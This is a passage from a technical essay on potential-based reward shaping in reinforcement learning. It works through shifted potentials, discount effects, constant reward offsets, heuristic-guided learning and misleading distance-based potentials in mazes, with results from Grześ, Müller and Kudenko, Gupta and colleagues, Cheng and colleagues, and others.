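Φ_b(s) = Φ(s) + b/(γ − 1)

The reward for every step that doesn't end the episode then increases by b, because γb/(γ − 1) − b/(γ − 1) = b. The potential still ranks the states in the same order, and the optimum doesn't change. If r is the task reward for an ordinary step, the right choice is b = (1 − γ)Q₀ − r. Substituting this into the first-update condition cancels Q₀ and r, leaving only the requirement that the original shaping term be positive for progress and negative otherwise.

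For the corridor with initial values of 2, b is 0.2, and the shift subtracts 2 from every potential. A step right from cell 2 now gives a reward of 0.34, above the required 0.2, and a step left gives −0.02, below it. This is because, by Wiewiora's result, raising the initial values by 2 and lowering the potential by 2 cancel out.

Müller and Kudenko tested the formula on a grid with γ = 0.95, using a potential based on the exact number of steps to the goal. The reward was 1 at the goal and 0 elsewhere, and training lasted 250,000 steps. They tried initial values of −1, 0 and 1, for which the matching values of the shift b are −0.05, 0 and 0.05. In each case, only the matching shift led to the optimal policy within the training budget, so a difference of 0.05 per step was enough to keep an agent with perfect guidance from learning that policy in time.

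With a task reward of −1 for every step, again only one shift worked for each initial value, and it worked unreliably. Across five runs, the agent either converged very quickly or never did. This happened because of how the shift treats the end of an episode. When the initial values are zero, the formula gives b = 1, which subtracts 20 from every potential but leaves the end state at zero, so the agent receives an extra 20 on the step that ends the episode. Episodes also ended after 250 steps, so some agents received this large reward away from the goal and kept returning to the same place. The best policy under this shaped reward is still to go to the goal, and with enough random exploration the agents would eventually have got there. The repair itself created this bad path, which is most likely where episodes are short or can end in several ways.

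Two further experiments used a deep Q-network (DQN), which replaces the table with a neural network. In Cart Pole, the task reward is 1 for every step until the pole falls or the cart leaves the track, and the potential rewarded keeping the pole upright. The formula gives a b of about −1. The agent did better than without shaping at every b of zero or below, and the exact value made little difference. Its performance was close to zero at every b above zero. The last step is a likely reason here too, because at γ = 0.99 a b of 0.5 adds 50 to the reward for dropping the pole.

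Mountain Car is a harder test. An underpowered car must rock back and forth to get out of a valley, with a reward of −1 per step. The potential was the car's speed, which is an imperfect guide because the car has to slow down each time it turns. Here the formula gives b of about 1. Over ten training runs per setting, only b = 0 and b = 1 solved the task reliably, and b = 1 gave the best policies. The time limit of 200 steps didn't cause the problem it had caused on the grid. So the formula gets the direction right with a network, and in Mountain Car roughly the size as well. Neither experiment tests the correction for the initial values, which is at most 0.01 with estimates between −1 and 1 and γ at 0.99.

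Multiplying the potential by a constant can't achieve the same effect, because a potential larger than the goal's reward makes the agent's first success look like a loss. The step into the goal gives a reward equal to the goal's reward minus the potential of the state before it. If the goal's reward is 1 and the agent's value table starts at zero, the potentials of the states next to the goal have to stay below 1.

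Scaling the shaping term can still help when the step reward hides the agent's progress. Grześ (2010), in *Improving Exploration in Reinforcement Learning through Domain Knowledge and Parameter Analysis*, multiplied a distance-based shaping term by factors from 0.1 to 10,000, with a task reward of −1 per step and no discounting (γ = 1). On a corridor-like walk of 64 cells, factors above 1 sped up learning, and even 10,000 did no harm. The first-update condition explains the improvement, because with zeros in the table, a move has to earn more than 0. A step forward earns −1 + 1 = 0 at the original scale, which is a tie, and −1 + 2 = +1 at double the scale. In a maze where the straight-line distance ignored the walls, a factor of 2 was best, and larger factors slowed learning because they also magnified the errors in the shaping term.

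### Progress that earns a penalty

A potential can rise steadily all the way to the goal and still pay a negative reward for a step towards it. The discount factor is the reason. If the potential goes from Φ(s) to Φ(s) + d, the shaping term is γ(Φ(s) + d) − Φ(s), which is positive only if

d > Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ

A step earns a positive shaping reward only if it raises the potential enough to offset the discount on the potential the agent already has. Suppose a robot takes 1,000 small control steps to bring its potential from 0 to 1, with γ = 0.99. Halfway there, each step gains 0.001 but would have to gain about 0.005, so moving forward gives a shaping reward of about −0.004, compared with −0.005 for standing still. Moving forward is still better, but if the agent's value table starts at zero, the estimates for both moves fall below zero, and the agent turns to moves it hasn't tried.

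In *Theoretical and Empirical Analysis of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Grześ and Kudenko (2009) analysed how the discount factor and the form of the potential affect learning. Grześ's thesis gives the full analysis. A designer can base the potential on distance to the goal either by counting up from 0 at the farthest cell or by using minus the distance, which is 0 at the goal. The two potentials give different shaping rewards, shown below for a walk of 16 steps with γ = 0.9.

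| Steps from the goal | Counting up: step forward | Counting up: step back again | Minus the distance: step forward | Minus the distance: step back again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.9 | −1.0 | 2.5 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 0.3 | −1.6 | 1.9 | 0 |
| 7 | 0 | −1.9 | 1.6 | −0.3 |
| 1 | −0.6 | −2.5 | 1.0 | −0.9 |

Counting up penalises progress near the goal. With steps of one unit, this begins once the potential exceeds γ/(1 − γ), which is 9 here and 99 at γ = 0.99. Minus the distance always rewards progress, but far from the goal it also rewards going back, and it pays the agent for standing still anywhere. (Müller and Kudenko's text places the trouble with positive potentials at the start of an episode. Their own inequality and Grześ's figures place it near the goal.)

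The two potentials differ only by a constant of 16, so by Wiewiora's result they are equivalent to two sets of initial values. Counting up gives the agent high initial estimates, so it searches widely and slowly, while minus the distance gives it low ones, so it tends to repeat itself. Without discounting, the constant cancels, and Grześ found exactly the same performance from both. In this walk, a shift halfway between the two, running from −8 to 8, rewards every step forward and penalizes every step back. But the agent then also gets a reward of 0.8 each time it walks into the wall at the far end.

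Grześ trained Sarsa agents with both versions at γ = 0.95, starting from zeros. With a task reward of −1 per step, the version that used minus the distance did better on a walk of 32 cells. At 40 cells it began very well, but the agent started to wander after around 200 episodes. On longer walks it never converged, and episodes ran to millions of steps. The distance is almost perfect advice in this task, so a poor guess didn't cause these failures.

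At 40 steps from the goal, after the task's penalty, a step forward earns 1.95 and a step back earns 0, so the agent can go back and forth there without ever receiving a negative reward. Ignoring the chance that a move slips, going back and forth forever has a shaped return of 20, only slightly less than the 22.6 for walking to the goal. Starting the table at a higher value, such as 100, let the agent reach the goal again. Under the first-update condition, a move must then earn more than 5, and no move at the far end does.

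With a reward of 1 at the goal and no step penalty, both versions had trouble. Using minus the distance as the potential kept the agent from reaching the goal in a reasonable time on walks of 32 cells or more. On a walk of 128 cells, a potential that counts up helped greatly at first, while the unshaped agent was still moving at random, but later did significantly worse than no shaping. At γ = 0.95, the shaping reward for a step forward is negative once the potential exceeds 19, which is the case on more than 100 of those cells.

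Grześ tried an obvious repair, giving a reward of exactly zero whenever a move left the agent where it was. Learning still failed when the potential was minus the distance, and it got worse when the potential counted up. In one maze, the agent fell into very long loops after about 900 episodes, because moves into a wall no longer carried a penalty while the estimates for other moves had become negative. Dropping γ from the shaping formula corrected the signs, and both versions then learned equally well on the 128-cell walk, but this change removes the guarantee of the right optimum.

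A potential that grows by a constant factor at each step, rather than by a constant amount, avoids the problem. If each step towards the goal multiplies the potential by k, the shaping term is (γk − 1)Φ(s), which is positive everywhere as long as k is greater than 1/γ. Müller and Kudenko used such potentials in their experiments with shifts, raising 32 to the power of a score between 0 and 1. Over the 48 steps of a 25 by 25 grid, the potential grows by a factor of about 1.075 per step, just above the 1.053 needed at γ = 0.95. In a task with continuous movement, some steps will still raise the score too little to make the shaping term positive, but the smallest sufficient gain in score no longer depends on how high the potential already is.

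### Adding a constant to every reward

Designers often add or subtract a constant without thinking of it as shaping, for instance to make all the rewards positive. If the task never ends, adding a constant c to every reward raises every value by c/(1 − γ) and doesn't change the ranking of policies, but it does change how the agent explores. *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2022) treats the added constant as a change in initial values. Adding c has the same effect as lowering all the initial values by c/(1 − γ), so at γ = 0.99 adding 0.5 is like starting every estimate 50 lower.

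Adding a negative constant to every reward therefore makes an agent explore, while adding a positive one makes it favor actions it has already tried. In a maze with a single reward of 1 at the far corner, Sun and colleagues found that subtracting a constant made Q-learning much faster and worked better than adding a bonus for rarely visited states. On Mountain Car and four small navigation tasks, a DQN with 0.5 subtracted from every reward explored better than one trained on the original rewards.

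The same experiments included a curiosity bonus called random network distillation. One network learns to copy the outputs of a fixed, random network, and the agent receives the copying error as a reward, which is large in unfamiliar states. A DQN did worse with this bonus than without it. At the beginning everything is unfamiliar, so the bonus is close to 1 everywhere and acts as a positive constant. Whatever the agent tries first therefore looks good, and the agent repeats it. Subtracting a constant so that the bonus was never positive made it helpful, and subtracting 1.5 worked better than subtracting 1.

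Adding a positive constant to the rewards is useful when an agent learns from recorded data and can't test its guesses. Sun and colleagues added 8 in most of their experiments of this kind, which made actions missing from the data look poor and improved performance. A negative constant made performance worse. The best constant varied from 1 in one task to 50 in another, and they have no theory for choosing it.

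All of this assumes that the task never ends, but most of these tasks do. Müller and Kudenko point out that in a task with an end, adding the same constant to every reward can change the best policy, just as a bonus for waiting near the goal can. In the corridor with γ = 0.9, suppose the designer adds 0.2 to every reward. Walking from cell 2 to the goal is now worth 0.81 + 0.2 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) = 1.35, but pacing for ever is worth 0.2/0.1 = 2, so the optimal policy is now the wrong one. A negative constant is a step penalty, which is harmless in a maze where only the goal ends the episode but risky where the agent can fail early.

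The safe way to add the constant is through a potential of c/(γ − 1) in every state except the terminal one, where the potential is zero. Ordinary steps still give an extra c, but the final step gives an extra c/(1 − γ), the discounted total the agent would have collected from the constant by continuing forever. In the corridor, this raises the extra reward on the last step from 0.2 to 2. Finishing now has a return of 2.81, compared with 2 for pacing, so the difference is 0.81, as it was under the task reward.

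## Estimating how much search a good shaped reward saves

If the shaped reward has the right optimum and its early rewards lead toward it, shaping should save the agent a good deal of search. How much it saves depends on the task, how good the designer's guess is, and whether the algorithm can use that guess. In 1999, Ng and colleagues reported "substantial reductions in learning time" from potentials based on distances and subgoals.

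### Two grids from the original paper

In the first task, as Klassen describes it, an agent crosses a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. Each move goes in the intended direction with probability 0.8 and in a random direction otherwise. Each step gives a reward of −1, with no discounting. Since each attempt to move toward the goal gains about 0.8 of a cell, the number of steps needed to reach it is roughly the distance divided by 0.8. Ng and colleagues used the negative of this estimate as one potential and half of that negative value as another, and compared both with no shaping.

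Away from the walls, the average reward for a single attempted move works out as follows.

| Potential | Move towards the goal | Move away from the goal |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 |
| Half the estimate | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| The full estimate | 0 | −2 |

Without shaping, the two moves look the same until the agent has found the goal and the effect has spread back through its value estimates. With either potential, they differ from the first step, so a guess that is wrong by a factor of two still favors the right move. The unshaped agent is a fairly strong baseline here because its value table starts at zero, so the step penalty already makes it search quite systematically. An agent whose only reward is at the goal would gain more from shaping.

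The second task adds four numbered flags, which the agent must collect in order before going to the goal. The potential is −t(4.5 − n)/5, where n is the number of flags collected and t is an estimate of the number of steps needed to reach the goal. With t = 40, each flag pays 8 and the goal pays the last 4, while the moves in between earn no shaping at all. The designer doesn't need to know where the flags are. The potential simply cuts one long search into five shorter ones. (Ng and colleagues also tried a more finely tuned estimate.)

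### Rewards that arrive sooner

Laud and DeJong (2003), in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning*, explain this kind of saving by the reward horizon, roughly the number of decisions an agent makes before it gets accurate feedback. A task has a reward horizon of H if, in every state the best policy visits, the agent can find the right first action, with a small chance of error, by solving a version of the task that stops after H steps. The returns must also have little enough noise that the agent can tell the best policy from its closest competitor.

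In the corridor, an unshaped agent starting in cell 2 needs a horizon of 3 steps, because it gets no reward before the goal. The helpful potential s/5 cuts the horizon to 1, because in every cell on the way a step right immediately earns more than a step left. The backwards potential leaves the horizon at 3. Multiplying that potential by five raises the horizon to 16, because over any shorter horizon the agent can do at least as well by ending in cell 0. So rewarding every step doesn't shorten the horizon unless the rewards are accurate.

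Laud and DeJong define the critical region as the states that the best policy visits. Their learner takes a state for which it hasn't fixed an action, tries every way of acting for H steps, fixes the best first action and moves on. With four actions and predictable moves, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 action sequences of five steps and 4 of one step. The learner repeats this for states in the critical region and can ignore most of the others. On a 100 by 100 grid with predictable moves, the shortest route from corner to corner visits 199 of the 10,000 cells.

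The resulting learning time is exponential in the reward horizon and a little more than proportional to the size of the critical region, and it doesn't depend on the number of states in the whole task. But the learner must be told the horizon, and the time also grows if some state it needs is hard to reach. (When moves have random outcomes, Laud and DeJong's formula counts too few policies, because a policy needs a choice of action for each outcome. With two actions, three possible outcomes per move and a horizon of 3, the formula gives 72, but there can be 2¹³ = 8,192.)

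They then tested the idea with ordinary Q-learning, which does not use reward horizons. A simulated two-legged walker had about 30 actions per episode to walk as far as it could. The shaping reward came after every action, or as an average after every 5 or every 15 actions. Averaged over ten runs, the distance first reached 11 metres after 1,400, 2,700 and 4,500 episodes respectively, compared with 7,000 without shaping.

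Shaping every action therefore made learning five times faster, which is a large saving but far from exponential. However, the experiment changed the size of the rewards as well as their delay. Giving the agent one average for every five actions cuts the total shaping reward to a fifth, which may explain part of the slowdown.

In his dissertation, *Theory and Application of Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Laud (2004) identifies a reward that always reduces the horizon to 1. This reward, which he calls opportunity value, is the benefit of being in the state an action leads to rather than the state the agent was in. It is in effect potential-based shaping with the optimal value function V\* as the potential. A designer who knew V\* would already have solved the task, so in practice the saving depends on how well the designer can approximate V\*.

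### Parts of the task the agent can skip

Gupta, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, measure how good an approximation has to be. The designer supplies a guess Ṽ(s) of the best return from each state, and the factor β, which is at least 1, measures how far the guess falls short:

V\*(s) ≤ βṼ(s) for every state s

If a state is worth 0.8 and the guess is 0.5, β must be at least 1.6. If the guess is zero for a state with positive value, no β is large enough.

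Gupta and colleagues build Ṽ into UCBVI, an algorithm that learns a model of the environment and plans with it. The agent never receives Ṽ as a reward. UCBVI adds a bonus for rarely tried actions, and this bonus shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of tries. Their version scales the bonus by Ṽ, so the agent spends less effort on states that can't be worth much. It also caps its value estimate for each state at βṼ(s).

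The cap lets the agent stop visiting whole regions. Suppose the agent is at a junction where the best route is worth 0.8, and the guess for the first state on the left is 0.3. With β = 1.5, the cap on that state is 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. Once the agent has made enough visits for the bonus to shrink, going left looks worse than 0.8, so the agent stops visiting that state and every other state it can only reach by going left. With β = 3, the cap would be 0.9, which is above 0.8, so it would not rule out going left.

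They illustrate this with a maze in which the agent starts in the middle and the goal is on one side. An uninformed agent explores both sides, while a good guess removes half the states. Their theorem bounds the regret, which is the total return the agent loses over T episodes by not following the best policy from the start. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the main term is

H β Ṽmax √(N A T)

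where H is now the length of an episode, Ṽmax is the largest guess, N is the number of states that the guess can't rule out, and A is the number of actions. A second term grows only with the logarithm of T, but it is large if the wrong turns are only slightly worse than the cap allows. Halving N divides the main term by about 1.4. The agent then needs half as many episodes to bring its average loss per episode down to a given level.

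The bound for ordinary UCBVI has H in place of βṼmax, and this can matter more than the number of states. In an episode of 100 steps with a single reward of 1, a guess with Ṽmax = 1 and β = 1.5 makes the main term about 67 times smaller. Much of that saving needs no sense of direction, however. A guess of 1 for every state satisfies the condition with β = 1 and shrinks the bound even further, although it rules out no part of the maze. (These are comparisons between upper bounds, so the saving in a real run may be quite different.)

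Gupta and colleagues tested the method in small mazes, using guesses they made by multiplying V\* by a random factor in each state. The version with both changes did best, and the cap usually helped more than the scaled bonus. The gain was large in a corridor where the agent started in the middle, with many irrelevant states on one side. It was much smaller when the agent started at one end, because the agent could then explore in only one direction and there was little to rule out. The algorithm can also choose β by trying several values during training. This worked about as well as knowing β in advance, but less well as β grew.

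Most designers can't expect to make guesses as good as those made from V\*. Halconruy (2025), in *Learning Upper Lower Value Envelopes to Shape Online RL*, points out that the theory assumes someone has supplied an accurate guess, and asks how an agent could learn one. *Automatic Reward Shaping from Confounded Offline Data* (2025) derives potentials from recorded data in which hidden factors may have influenced the choices. It adds a true potential-based term to the reward, and proves that this improves efficiency when the potential is at least V\* and at most the episode length.

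Wiewiora's equivalence means that such a potential acts like optimistic initial values that can still be lower in poor states, so the agent stops exploring those states sooner. But here too, the proof covers a modified version of Q-learning, in which the exploration bonus and the limits on value estimates depend on the potential. In an August 2026 review of the field, Bahrpeyma still describes the analyses of shaping's benefits as partial.

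### Looking less far ahead

A potential can contain everything the agent needs and still not speed up learning, as Cheng, Kolobov and Swaminathan (2021) explain in *Heuristic-Guided Reinforcement Learning*. If the potential is V\*, the agent only needs to take whichever action gives the highest immediate shaped reward. But a standard algorithm keeps the original discount factor and still estimates returns over the full horizon, so errors in its estimates of later states can outweigh the correct immediate signal.

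Their method, HuRL, tells the algorithm to look less far ahead and fills in the missing future with a guess h(s), which they call a heuristic. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the mix:

new reward = r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)
new discount factor = λγ

Setting λ = 1 gives the original task, while at λ = 0 the agent looks only one step ahead and relies on the heuristic for everything after that. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 1, the agent looks ahead about 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps. Lowering λ to 0.95 shortens this to about 17. HuRL raises λ towards 1 during training, so the heuristic matters less as the agent gains experience.

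The method is closely related to potential-based shaping. Splitting γh(s′) into two parts gives

r + γh(s′) − h(s) = [r + (1 − λ)γh(s′)] + [λγh(s′) − h(s)]

The first bracket is HuRL's reward, and the second is a potential-based term for the new discount factor. HuRL therefore has the same best policy as an agent that receives the ordinary shaped reward but learns with a discount of λγ. The mismatched discount factors leave a bonus for high-potential states, as leaving γ out of the shaping term does, but here the bonus replaces some of the value lost by discounting later rewards more heavily. The best policy can still differ from that of the original task.

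Cheng and colleagues split the final policy's loss into two parts. One is regret, the loss from not having fully solved the shortened problem, which is easier to reduce when λ is small. The other is bias, the loss from solving a different problem than the task, which disappears at λ = 1. The bias is also zero at any λ if h equals V\*. If h is within ε of V\* everywhere, give or take a constant, they bound the bias by

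ε(1 − λγ)²/(1 − γ)²

At γ = 0.99 this is about 35ε for λ = 0.95 and 10,000ε for λ = 0, so a short horizon requires a very good guess. (They conclude that only the ordering of states matters, which goes a little too far. Adding a constant to h changes nothing, but stretching the gaps between states can change the best policy.)

Their example is a chain of ten states in which the agent starts in state 3. Leaving state 2 to the left gives a reward of 0.1. Going right gives a penalty of 0.2 at state 4 but brings rewards later, and with γ = 0.9 the best policy is always to go right. If λ is 0.5 and the heuristic is zero everywhere, the penalty outweighs the later rewards and the policy becomes short-sighted.

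They then used the values of that short-sighted policy as a heuristic, which again gave the wrong policy at λ = 0.5. When they instead used the values of a policy that moves at random, the agent found the best policy at λ = 0.5. The random policy earns even less than the short-sighted one from the starting state, but its values rise and fall along the chain in the same way as V\*. The short-sighted policy's values were only sure to lead to the best policy as λ approached 1.

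In the corridor, the backwards guess can't change the best policy when used as a potential in ordinary shaping, but it can when used as a heuristic. At λ = 0.5, walking from cell 2 to cell 0 and staying there is worth 0.56, compared with 0.29 for walking to the goal, so the optimal policy from cell 2 is now the wrong one. Raising λ to 0.9 makes the goal the better choice again, by 0.67 to 0.36.

A good heuristic can greatly speed up learning in practice. Cheng and colleagues trained a simulated robot arm to reach a target, with a task reward of −1 per step until it got there. Their heuristic was based on the distance between hand and target. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a common algorithm for continuous control, learned poorly with the task reward and did even worse with the heuristic as a potential. With HuRL, SAC reached the best performance much faster.

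They attribute the potential's poor result to SAC's sensitivity to the scale of its rewards, which the potential changed, and to the lack of any signal that SAC could use a shorter horizon. The comparison was not entirely even, since they tuned HuRL's λ schedule in each environment but describe no similar tuning of the potential. Such tuning mattered a great deal in Müller and Kudenko's experiments.

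On four simulated walking and swimming tasks, HuRL generally sped up learning by using a heuristic learned from recorded attempts, but the gain was minor for the running robot, and the swimming robot may have settled on a worse policy. On a hopping robot, a nearly constant λ of 0.95 worked best, and performance fell above 0.98. Shortening the horizon without a heuristic, by setting h to zero, gave no improvement over SAC when both started from a policy copied from the recordings. The saving seems to depend on both the heuristic and an algorithm that relies on it.

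### When the guess is too low on the right route

Poor guesses slow learning most when they are about the few states that the agent has to pass through. Gupta and colleagues found that poor guesses in open grids did little harm until they became very poor, because the agent could reach the goal by many routes. In corridors, poor guesses along the only routes to the goal slowed learning significantly.

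Suppose the best route is worth 0.8 and leads through a doorway, and another route is worth 0.7. The guess for the doorway is 0.4. The effect of this underestimate depends on how the algorithm uses the guess.

- With a potential, the agent starts out with too low an estimate of the doorway and may avoid it for a long time. Once it has tried the route often enough, the estimate corrects itself.
- With HuRL, the agent may prefer the other route while λ is low. The error fades as λ rises, provided that the agent still explores the doorway.
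- With a cap and β = 1.5, the agent can never value the doorway above 0.6. It settles on the route worth 0.7, and more training doesn't help.

The third case breaks the condition V\* ≤ βṼ, so the theorem doesn't apply. Raising β to 2 restores the condition but also loosens the cap on every other state, so the agent has to search more of the maze. A guess that is too low by the same factor everywhere is much less of a problem than one that is too low in a single doorway, because β can correct a uniform error while preserving the comparison between states.

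Cheng and colleagues nevertheless recommend heuristics that underestimate rather than overestimate, which seems to contradict the other two papers. The advice differs because a cap can only rule states out, while a heuristic also attracts the agent to states. So their bound on the bias has two parts, one for undervaluing states along the best route and one for overvaluing states the agent visits. A heuristic can be too low almost everywhere without doing harm, as long as it is high enough on the best route.

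They give a simple test for the second part. A heuristic is improvable if looking one step ahead never lowers it, so in every state some action must make r + γh(s′) at least as large as h(s). The values of any real policy pass this test. The backwards guess fails it in cell 0, where h is 0.8 but the best one-step lookahead value is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. The bad heuristic in the ten-state chain passes because it comes from a real policy. It fails the first part because that policy never incurs the penalty, so its values for the states before the penalty leave out the rewards beyond it.

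### Gaps between actions

In *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning*, Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) look for rewards with a large action gap, the difference in value between the best action and the second best. A larger gap makes small errors in the agent's estimates less likely to change its choice. On a chain of 60 states with γ = 0.95, the smallest gap is about 0.0024 when only the goal is rewarded. Giving a reward of −1 per step instead raises it to about 0.0485, and Q-learning is much faster.

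A potential can't widen these gaps, but it can change how far ahead the agent must look for the right action to have the highest value. Sowerby and colleagues measure this with the subjective discount, the lowest discount factor at which the reward still leads to the intended policy. Among random rewards for a small grid, those with a low subjective discount generally led to faster learning. Among rewards from their own optimiser, however, an intermediate subjective discount worked best.

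Extra rewards along the way can make this measure worse. On the 60-state chain, Sowerby and colleagues combined a cost of 1 per step with a reward of 1 at the goal, which gave a subjective discount of about 0.924. They then made every third state a subgoal with a cost of only 0.7. The subjective discount rose to 0.951, and the agent learned more slowly than without subgoals. Subgoal rewards that increased towards the goal lowered the discount to 0.823 and made learning significantly faster. Setting a reward for every state could do better still, but one such design, with an action gap near zero, did much worse.

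A designer can calculate this on a small copy of the task by keeping the shaped rewards fixed and solving for the best policy at lower and lower discount factors. In the corridor, if every cell must have a gap of at least 0.01, the helpful potential gives the right policy even at a discount factor of 0. The unshaped reward gives it down to about 0.35, and the backwards potential only down to about 0.78.

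## Finding dead ends that the shaped reward makes attractive

Designers often try distance to the goal as their first potential, but a single wall can make it misleading. Suppose a wall separates the agent from the goal, and the potential is Φ(s) = 1 − d/10, where d is the straight-line distance to the goal in cells. In front of the wall, the agent is two cells from the goal, so the potential is 0.8. The only way through is a gap further along the wall, six cells from the goal, where the potential is 0.4. The agent's potential therefore has to fall by half before the agent can reach the goal.

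An average over all the cells of a large room would overstate how well this potential guides the agent. A step closer to the goal is the right step in nearly every cell, but the agent doesn't visit all cells equally often. It keeps moving closer to the goal until it reaches one of the few cells where that is the wrong move.

The best policy still goes through the gap, because the shaping term is potential-based, and staying at the wall earns nothing over time, unlike a loop that yields reward on every pass. Shaping can still misdirect learning, and how badly depends on two errors. The first is that the potential is too high at the wall relative to the gap, which the agent corrects just by spending time at the wall. The second is that the potential may be too low at the gap relative to some smaller reward the agent has already found, which the agent corrects only if it happens to try the gap.

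### Wearing down an overrated cell

Wiewiora proved that a potential acts like a set of initial values, so every action in the cell at the wall starts at 0.8 and every action at the gap starts at 0.4. Suppose γ is 0.99 and the learning rate is 0.1. When the agent walks into the wall, it stays where it is and receives no reward, so the new target is 0.99 × 0.8. The estimate moves a tenth of the way to that target and loses 0.1%. It needs about 690 such updates to fall from 0.8 to 0.4.

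That is the cost for one action. An agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will switch to another one as soon as the first has fallen a little, so it has to wear down all the actions that keep it near the wall. In a closed-off room of 100 cells that all start at 0.8, with four actions in each, this takes about 277,000 updates. Müller and Kudenko gave their agents only 250,000 steps to learn a whole grid. (The estimates at the gap also rise whenever the agent steps back towards the wall, because the next cell still looks valuable, and this adds to the delay.)

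In general, the number of updates for each action is about

ln(Φ_high / Φ_low) / [α(1 − γ)]

where Φ_high is the potential in the dead end and Φ_low is the lowest potential on the way out. The discount factor matters more than the potentials do. At γ = 0.9 the same action needs about 70 updates, and at γ = 0.999 it needs about 6,900. A designer who raises γ so that the agent plans further ahead also makes every dead end last longer.

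A small penalty for each step helps. With a task reward of −0.01 per step, the action falls from 0.8 to 0.4 in about 250 updates instead of 690. But a step penalty is risky if the agent can end the episode early by failing.

The formula requires positive potentials. If the designer leaves out the 1 and uses Φ(s) = −d/10, the cell at the wall starts at −0.2 and the gap at −0.6. This negative potential rewards the agent for standing still, as it does on Grześ's long walks, so the dead end never becomes less attractive and only random moves can get the agent out.

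### Trying an underrated route

Now suppose there is a second exit on the agent's side of the wall, worth 0.5 from where the agent stands. The estimates for staying on that side fall towards 0.5 and stop there, because that is the exit's true value. A three-step route from the same spot leads to the goal, which is worth 1, but the potential starts every cell on that route at 0.4, so the agent has no reason to take the route.

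With epsilon-greedy exploration at ε = 0.05 and four actions, the chance of picking one particular action at random is 0.05/4, or 1 in 80. If the agent prefers to turn back at each point, it reaches the goal only by making three specific random moves in a row, which has a chance of 1 in 512,000 per attempt. An agent that passes the start of the route once per episode would need about 512,000 episodes on average. (Its chances are better on its first visit to a cell, while all the moves there are still tied.)

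One success may not be enough, either. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first arrival at the goal raises the estimate for the last step from 0.4 to 0.46, but turning back instead is worth 0.49. The agent has to reach the goal again before it prefers the last step, and the route then needs two random moves instead of three. Algorithms that store past experience and learn from it repeatedly can avoid the wait for a second success, but not the wait for the first.

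More exploration makes the agent far more likely to find the route. At ε = 0.5, the chance per attempt is 1 in 512. Many training schedules start with a high ε and lower it, so an agent that hasn't found the route by the time ε reaches 0.05 probably never will.

Each further step on the route multiplies the search time by 80, so the search time grows exponentially with the length of the underrated stretch. In the abstract of *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms*, Koenig and Simmons (1996) credit the exponential result to earlier work and say they prove that the designer can make the search tractable simply by penalising every action or changing the initial values.

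*Exploration with and without a Map* (Koenig and Simmons, 1993) describes a row of numbered states with the goal at the end. In each state, one action leads a step forward and the others lead back to each of the earlier states. If the agent's estimates all start at zero and only the goal gives a reward, all actions look equally good, so the agent moves at random. With ten states, it then needs about 703,000 steps on average to reach the goal. An agent that always heads for the nearest action it hasn't tried needs 165 steps, even if it tries the forward action last in every state.

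Q-learning comes close to this systematic search if the estimates start at zero and every action has a reward of -1, because those starting values are optimistic. Koenig and Simmons report that its worst case grows with the cube of the number of states, and they show that no algorithm that starts without a map has a worst case that grows more slowly.

The same penalty quickly gets the agent past the wall. Suppose the potential is minus the distance, there is no discounting, the learning rate is 1 and each step costs 1. The estimates start at −2 for the dead-end cell and −6 for the gap, and each attempt to stay lowers an estimate by 1, so four attempts per action are enough. But the penalty only corrects estimates that are too high. If the agent has found a nearby exit whose true value is above the starting value of the better route, its estimates stop falling before the better route looks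 preferable, and it again has to wait for a run of random moves.

### Mazes where getting closer is no help

The same hint can be useful in one maze and useless in another. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) evolved neural networks to steer a simulated robot through two mazes, both with dead ends that lead towards the goal. Instead of using reinforcement learning, the program bred new networks from the highest-scoring ones. One version scored each network by how close the robot was to the goal when time ran out. A second, novelty search, ignored the goal and scored each network by how far the robot finished from where earlier robots had finished. A third assigned scores at random.

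| Maze | Closeness to the goal | Novelty | Random scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 runs solved | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 3 of 40 | 39 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 2 of 100 | 5 of 100 | not reported |

In the medium maze, scoring robots by closeness to the goal solved the maze in every run, while random scores solved it in about half. Closeness needed about 56,000 evaluations on average, compared with 18,000 for novelty. In the hard maze, the robot has to pass through areas much further from the goal, and closeness did no better than random scores even with 250,000 evaluations.

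In both mazes, a robot that reached the goal got the best possible score, since no robot could be closer to the goal. The failure in the hard maze therefore came from the score leading the search along a bad path. A designer who tested the score only on the medium maze would have had no warning of this.

The last row shows a limit of rewarding novelty. With two outer walls removed, a robot could keep finishing in new places just by wandering into the empty space outside the maze. Novelty solved this maze in only 5% of runs, which was not significantly better than closeness.

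*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) reports the same kind of failure with reinforcement learning. The agent moved through a continuous maze of 10 by 10 units, starting near one corner with the goal near the opposite one, and had 50 steps per episode. It could observe its own coordinates and the goal's, but not the walls. At the end of each episode it received a reward of 1 if it had reached the goal, and otherwise the negative of its distance from the goal. It was trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. In all five runs the agent learned to go into a corridor at the top of the maze and never reached the goal.

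Trott and colleagues point out that this reward is highest at the goal, so it preserves the global optimum. This holds if some policy can reach the goal every time. But the reward can misrank the policies an agent passes through before it learns such a policy. An agent that succeeds in 60% of episodes and finishes 5 units away in the rest scores 0.6 − 0.4 × 5 = −1.4. An agent that always stops 1 unit short of the goal, behind a wall, scores −1. The agent that never succeeds scores higher, so an agent that has begun to find the goal may increase its reward by going back to the dead end.

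Their remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs the agent twice from the same start with the same goal. Each of the two attempts treats the place where the other ended as somewhere to avoid. A successful attempt still earns 1, and a failed one earns

min[0, −(distance to the goal) + (distance to the other attempt's end)]

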